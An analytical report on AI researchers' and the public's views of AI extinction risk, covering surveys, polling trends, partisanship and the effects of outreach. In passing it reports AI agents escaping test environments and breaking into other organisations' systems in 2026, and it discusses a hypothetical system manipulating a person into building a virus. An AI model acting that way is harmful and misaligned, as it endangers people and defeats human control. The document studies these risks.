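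The wording of the survey question affected the answers as much as a year of rapid progress in AI did. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some participants in 2023 about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, and others about the same outcome from humans being unable to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome from AI in general. But the median estimate was 10% for losing control and 5% for the general question.

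Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that framing the question around extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A researcher who had never considered the possibility may write 5% because zero seems arrogant. This is a fair criticism of the smaller answers, but it does not as easily explain the 26% of respondents who gave at least a one-in-four chance.

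The low response rate is a bigger problem. If, hypothetically, the 90% who ignored the 2024 invitation would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6%, not 18%. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but comparing groups can't rule out that sceptics within each group were less likely to respond.

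Answers to other questions suggest that respondents probably weren't just echoing other people's alarm. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A sample full of campaigners wouldn't have split so evenly. The survey also predates the hacks and resignations of 2026, so respondents weren't reacting to those events, but the results may be out of date. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less.

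Most AI researchers worry more about other problems than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can take a 10% risk of disaster seriously and still worry more often about something more immediate.

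AI experts are in some respects less worried than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. By October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The public can't have learned this general pessimism from experts as a group, since most of them don't share it, but it may have learned the specific fear of extinction from some of them.

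### Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey that gave AI experts short passages to read. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers. He asked how well they knew terms such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. About 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

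People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The difference was larger on a more practical question. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

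Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Alternatively, people who are already worried may seek out papers on the subject, or people who join a particular community may pick up its vocabulary and its worries together. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", another of Field's test terms, so knowing the term is a sign of having read his work as well as of knowing the field.

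The sample makes the last explanation hard to dismiss. Around 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also attended, and they were far more worried than the other respondents. Suppose they scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference among everyone else. With a typical spread of answers, those ten or so people would by themselves produce a correlation of about −0.19, nearly the whole effect. The two-point gap is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

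The reading passages tested more directly whether a little knowledge causes concern, because Field assigned them at random. They barely changed anyone's opinion, which counts against that idea. However, only 87 people reached the passages, or about 22 per passage, so the survey would probably have missed a modest effect. The passages were also only a few pages long. A longer introduction, such as Wikipedia's article on AI alignment, might have more effect. Researchers could test this by paying a random half of a few hundred conference authors to study one, then surveying all of them six months later.

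Field's results suggest that experts disagree mainly about whether advanced AI will be a controllable tool or something more like an agent with drives of its own. Experts who expect a tool will find arguments about self-preservation irrelevant, however well they know them. The two groups overlap, though. Of the respondents, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

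### When do worried researchers speak up?

Researchers may keep quiet about a danger because they fear losing their jobs or seeming odd to colleagues. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter. They wrote that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Coxon claimed that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

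Public attention can show researchers that many people will take them seriously, and it can show them which colleagues agree with them. Employees of Google and OpenAI relied on the second effect in a 2026 letter about military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that they said officials were trying to divide the companies, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

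Several researchers spoke up within days of Coxon's post. Hubinger gave his estimate, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two later estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI.

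Two employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025, and nine months later more than a thousand employees of leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The later letter was less risky to sign because it asked for government help, and employees signed it alongside their own bosses, rather than endorsing a ban on what their employers were trying to build. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the request. The hack had also given employees a new reason to worry. Even so, almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names, so some evidently still thought it risky to sign.

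Experts who are worried about AI are more likely to be heard than those who aren't. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and few reporters will ask. When Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, it admitted that it had found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One of the 12, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Such interviews are therefore good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but they can't show how many.

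### How much does agreement prove?

A hundred experts who reach the same conclusion separately are much more convincing than a hundred who read the same book. Statisticians can express the difference as an *effective number* of experts. Suppose that *n* experts make equally large errors on average, and that the average correlation between the errors of any two of them is *r*. Averaging their estimates then reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

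*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 5. The correlations below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real one. The right-hand column uses the 1,489 people who answered one of the extinction questions in the 2024 survey.

| Correlation | 100 experts count as | 1,489 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,489 |
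| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation (*r*) of 0.2, almost 1,400 additional experts add practically nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. An organiser who wants a more convincing statement should therefore look for signatories who reached their views in a different way, not simply for more signatories. For example, a security engineer who has investigated an escape by AI agents adds more than another reader of *Superintelligence*.

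In an extreme example of shared sources, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk warns that the answers aren't independent judgments, because they probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts. People also influence each other's answers. The study of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers before answering again. That can correct careless mistakes but also makes the final answers less independent.

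The formula accounts only for shared errors, but people also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Chemists learn from much the same textbooks, and their agreement about the boiling point of water is still reliable because anyone can check it with a thermometer, whereas nobody can check an estimate of extinction that way. The discount also applies to sceptics, who may share teachers and professional habits too.

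### What do sceptical experts say?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that prominent researchers' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe range from 0% to almost 100%, with Yann LeCun at the bottom and Eliezer Yudkowsky near the top. A range that wide suggests that some of them, and possibly all, have a poor method for estimating the risk.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Someone who predicts extinction within ten years and is wrong can always move the date. People worried about extinction can partly answer her by predicting the steps that would come first, such as agents escaping from test environments, which did happen. But they should also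 say what would lower their estimates of the risk, and few of the public warnings do.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could wipe people out with a virus. He says that designing a virus is only a start, because someone has to assemble it in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and a single misplaced piece ruins it. If this were easy, he argues, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The system would then not need hands of its own, but the work would still be difficult, and many skilled people fail at it despite trying their best.

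Xing's objection is strongest against confident predictions that everyone will die within a few years. It is weaker against predictions of permanent disempowerment, the other half of the AI Impacts question, because a system could take control of institutions and infrastructure without killing anyone. Larsen and others can also reply that a superintelligent system would find a method nobody has thought of. They may be right, but this is the kind of claim Khlaaf complains about, since no evidence about viruses or laboratories could count against it.

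LeCun is also worried about AI, but his concern is who controls it. TVW quotes him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will "mediate all of our information diet". Other sceptics add that fear of doomsday could produce rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. The two camps therefore conflict over policy even where both want governments to act. For example, a law that allowed only a handful of licensed companies to train the most powerful systems might reassure Hubinger but would bring about much of what LeCun fears.

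## Has public concern grown, and did outreach cause it?

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, when AI safety groups had spent little on public outreach. Overall concern, as measured by the longest-running poll question, has hardly changed since, although young adults have become more worried and some other groups less worried. Outreach may have contributed to these changes, but nobody appears to have published a study that separates its effect from other causes.

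### What do the repeated polls show?

Pollsters can measure a trend only if they ask the same question in the same words each time. Our World in Data points out that most surveys about AI are snapshots and that comparable figures over many years are rare. One of the best series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who said it did:

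| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Overall concern rose by 14 points in one year and then levelled off. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

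Whether concern appears to have grown can also depend on the starting year. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A campaigner can therefore report an eight-point rise since 2025, while an AI company can report a one-point fall since 2023.

Worry about extinction dipped and recovered in a similar way. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race:

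| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first of these polls came weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, so it can't show how worried people were beforehand. The later changes are also uncertain. The June 2025 poll described by YouGov (2025) had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had the same margin, a difference of nearly six points could arise by chance, and the actual rise of six points was just above that.

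### How do awareness, belief and priority differ?

Awareness has grown. Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly.

Estimates of how many people believe in the gravest danger depend heavily on wording. Three polls from the summer and autumn of 2026 got very different answers:

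- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".
- In a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a *high* risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) presents in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% said that extinction because of AI was *likely*.

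Comparing YouGov's 46% from 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% would therefore give a false impression of a surge. Even within a single poll, the figure depends on which levels of concern are counted. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of Americans were concerned about this in mid-2025, but only 41% were very or extremely concerned.

Support for rules is high, but pollsters seem to have repeated few questions that would show whether it has grown. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Gottfried and colleagues report that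 the share of people with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026.

Jain's poll, from just before the summer's incidents, is the most useful on priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't name it, which leaves about 2% who did both:

*voters who thought extinction likely: 2 ÷ 27 = about 7% named AI*

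*all other voters: 4 ÷ 73 = about 5% named AI*

Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people treated it as a priority. People who believe this may think extinction is far off, or that no politician can prevent it. Persuading millions more people that extinction is likely might therefore do little to raise AI's rank among national issues.

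### Did concern about loss of control fall by half?

Campaigners who want to talk less about extinction sometimes quote the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But 80,000 Hours writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing "dangerously fast". If both claims were right, people would be much less worried about losing control than they were two years earlier, but still alarmed by how fast AI is advancing.

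The Seismic Foundation's own publications give little support for the fall. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey can't measure a two-year change, so the earlier figure must come from another poll, perhaps with different countries or answer options. The press release for the foundation's report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), gives no figure for loss of control. The only 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their children developed a romantic relationship with an AI. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which two of the foundation's staff helped to write, instead describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%, and cites the foundation's report as one of its sources.

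One possible explanation is that someone compared people who were at least somewhat concerned in one poll with only the very concerned in another. Verasight's two figures, 69% and 41%, are far enough apart that this comparison could produce most of such a fall without anyone changing their mind. The YouGov series is a better guide to what happened, at least in America. Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, but by June 2025, when the foundation did its survey, it was only three points below its April 2023 level.

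The claim by 80,000 Hours is closer to the evidence but overstates it. In February 2026 Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in October the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found 64%, but neither poll covered whether the pace was dangerous. The two polls don't show a steady trend either, because 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure and 75% of the rest said "too quickly", while the later poll's three published answers add up to 99%.

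### What else could have made people worried?

*Everyday use of chatbots* probably didn't cause the 2023 jump, because only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT that year. People who use AI a lot also tend to like it. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 Americans, found a similar pattern among daily users. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so these figures can't show how using it affects opinion. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, yet they have become more worried.

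*Job fears* fit the recent changes better. The table below compares Pew's figures for 2024 and 2026, in percentage points:

| Age | Rise in "AI will lead to fewer jobs" | Change in "more concerned than excited" |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65+ | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its general concern rose. With only four groups, this order would arise by chance one time in 24, and people who turn against AI for another reason may also start to expect job losses. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if worries about jobs were driving the change.

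Job fears are a weaker explanation for the revival of concern about extinction. YouGov found that the share of American workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31% between August 2024 and June 2025. Concern about extinction rose over roughly the same period.

Much of the pessimism seems to come from what people hear about AI rather than what happens to them. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, and the share who thought it would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Yet people's sense of how much AI affected their daily lives had hardly changed. Outreach could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary news coverage.

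*Data-centre disputes* can't explain the 2023 jump, because they became a national issue later. They probably explain some of the recent hostility to AI, since about two-thirds of Americans oppose building more data centres. But higher electricity bills don't give people a new reason to expect AI to cause human extinction.

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, changed general opinion less than one might expect. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely differed, with 53% saying more harm in September. Even after the hacks, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents. The incidents may have affected how much people cared more than what they believed, since the pollster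 David Shor found AI's salience rising quickly that September.

*Warnings from company heads* are the hardest cause to assess. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people can distrust an executive and still believe him when he says his product is dangerous. These warnings also reach the public through the same videos and news stories as the campaigners' warnings, so it is hard to separate their effects with a poll.

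The timing suggests that outreach was not the main cause of the national rise, because the field's spending grew in 2025 and 2026, after Pew's total had levelled off. But two organisations in the field published widely reported statements in 2023, which may have contributed to the jump. Outreach through YouTube and TikTok could also help explain why concern among under-30s rose by eight points in each of the last two years. Or it may have kept the total from falling as more people got used to chatbots.

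### How could researchers tell the causes apart?

Even a successful video could have too small an effect to show up in these polls, so a flat poll isn't evidence that the AI 2027 video failed. The video drew 8.9 million views. If half came from American adults, nobody watched twice and one viewer in ten became concerned as a result, that would be 445,000 people, or about 0.17% of the country's roughly 265 million adults. A poll with a four-point margin of error could not detect a change that small.

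A campaign could learn more by advertising in a random half of the country's media markets and then polling people in both halves. Even if people in the same market were no more alike in their views than people in different markets, researchers would need about 39,000 respondents in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference. They would need about 4,400 in each half to detect a three-point difference, which a campaign with a budget of $8 million could afford.

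Surveys that follow the same people over time would help separate the effect of outreach from other possible causes of concern. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it may already have several years of answers from some of them. It could check whether people grew more worried after they started using chatbots, or after AI came up at their workplace. Asking whether they have watched AI safety videos would also help, although people who are already worried may be more likely to watch them.

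Films have a fixed release date, so researchers can poll people just before and after it. *From catastrophic to concrete* credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with raising public concern, and researchers could test whether *The AI Doc* did something similar. They would also have to poll people who didn't see the film, whereas Kestin and Soares surveyed only the audience at their Harvard talk. The two Quinnipiac polls come closer to a national before-and-after comparison, but the summer's incidents and several campaigns all happened between them, so the polls can't isolate the effect of any one.

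### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Until recently, Republicans were slightly more worried about AI than Democrats. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reproduces a Pew analysis, reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Later that year, a study of 16 specific worries, described by Travis M. in *What's scaring people about AI?*, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

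Since then a gap has opened in the other direction. The clearest evidence is the question about the end of the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Other polls from October 2026 agree:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
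| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction is a worse sign for campaigners than the polls showing that a majority of Republicans also opposed data centres. But the gap opened because liberals became more worried. If conservatives were rejecting the issue because liberals had adopted it, their concern should have fallen, and it did not.

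A likely reason is that people take cues from their party's leaders. Donald Trump has championed AI and called warnings about it a "hoax", which gives liberals a reason to take the warnings more seriously and conservatives a reason not to. Another possible reason comes from message tests by Engagious, in which warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convinced liberals more than conservatives. Outreach that relied on such warnings could have widened the gap while raising the national average.

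Agreement on what the government should do has lasted better. Most Democrats and most Republicans still think it very important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, and few Americans think either party handles AI better. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

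### Which political results can outreach claim?

*Effective AI Outreach* says that the 2023 pause letter, along with media attention and advocacy, put AI on the policy agenda and led to Britain's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order. Officials responded within months, and some of them quoted the experts' warnings. But governments were already interested in AI because of ChatGPT. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero, so if the letter influenced governments, it probably did so by impressing officials rather than by creating public pressure.

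Advocates also count the November 2026 elections as a success, because most of the congressional candidates Public First supported won. But many of the group's advertisements didn't mention AI, and the exit poll that found AI important to most voters covered AI and data centres together, so it doesn't measure how many cared about AI apart from electricity and water. Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* takes the results as a sign of concern about data centres, jobs and other harms. That fits what the candidates talked about, so the elections are a poor test of whether outreach about loss of control worked.

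Yassamin Ansari and Greg Casar have called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, which is closer to what campaigners asked for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reportedly persuaded Casar, which is good evidence that a book can influence a legislator, but doesn't show that his voters played any part. Neither proposal has become law.

The White House also acted in September, when Trump said that technology executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Campaigners could reasonably argue that a president who calls the danger a hoax would not have acted without public pressure. He could equally have been responding to the hacks or helping the companies avoid stricter rules. Voluntary promises also fall well short of what most campaigners want.

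ControlAI could test part of its influence on Congress. It sends people's letters for them, so it knows how many went to each member. If it ran extra advertising in randomly chosen districts, it could compare the later statements, bill sponsorships and votes of those districts' representatives with those of other representatives.
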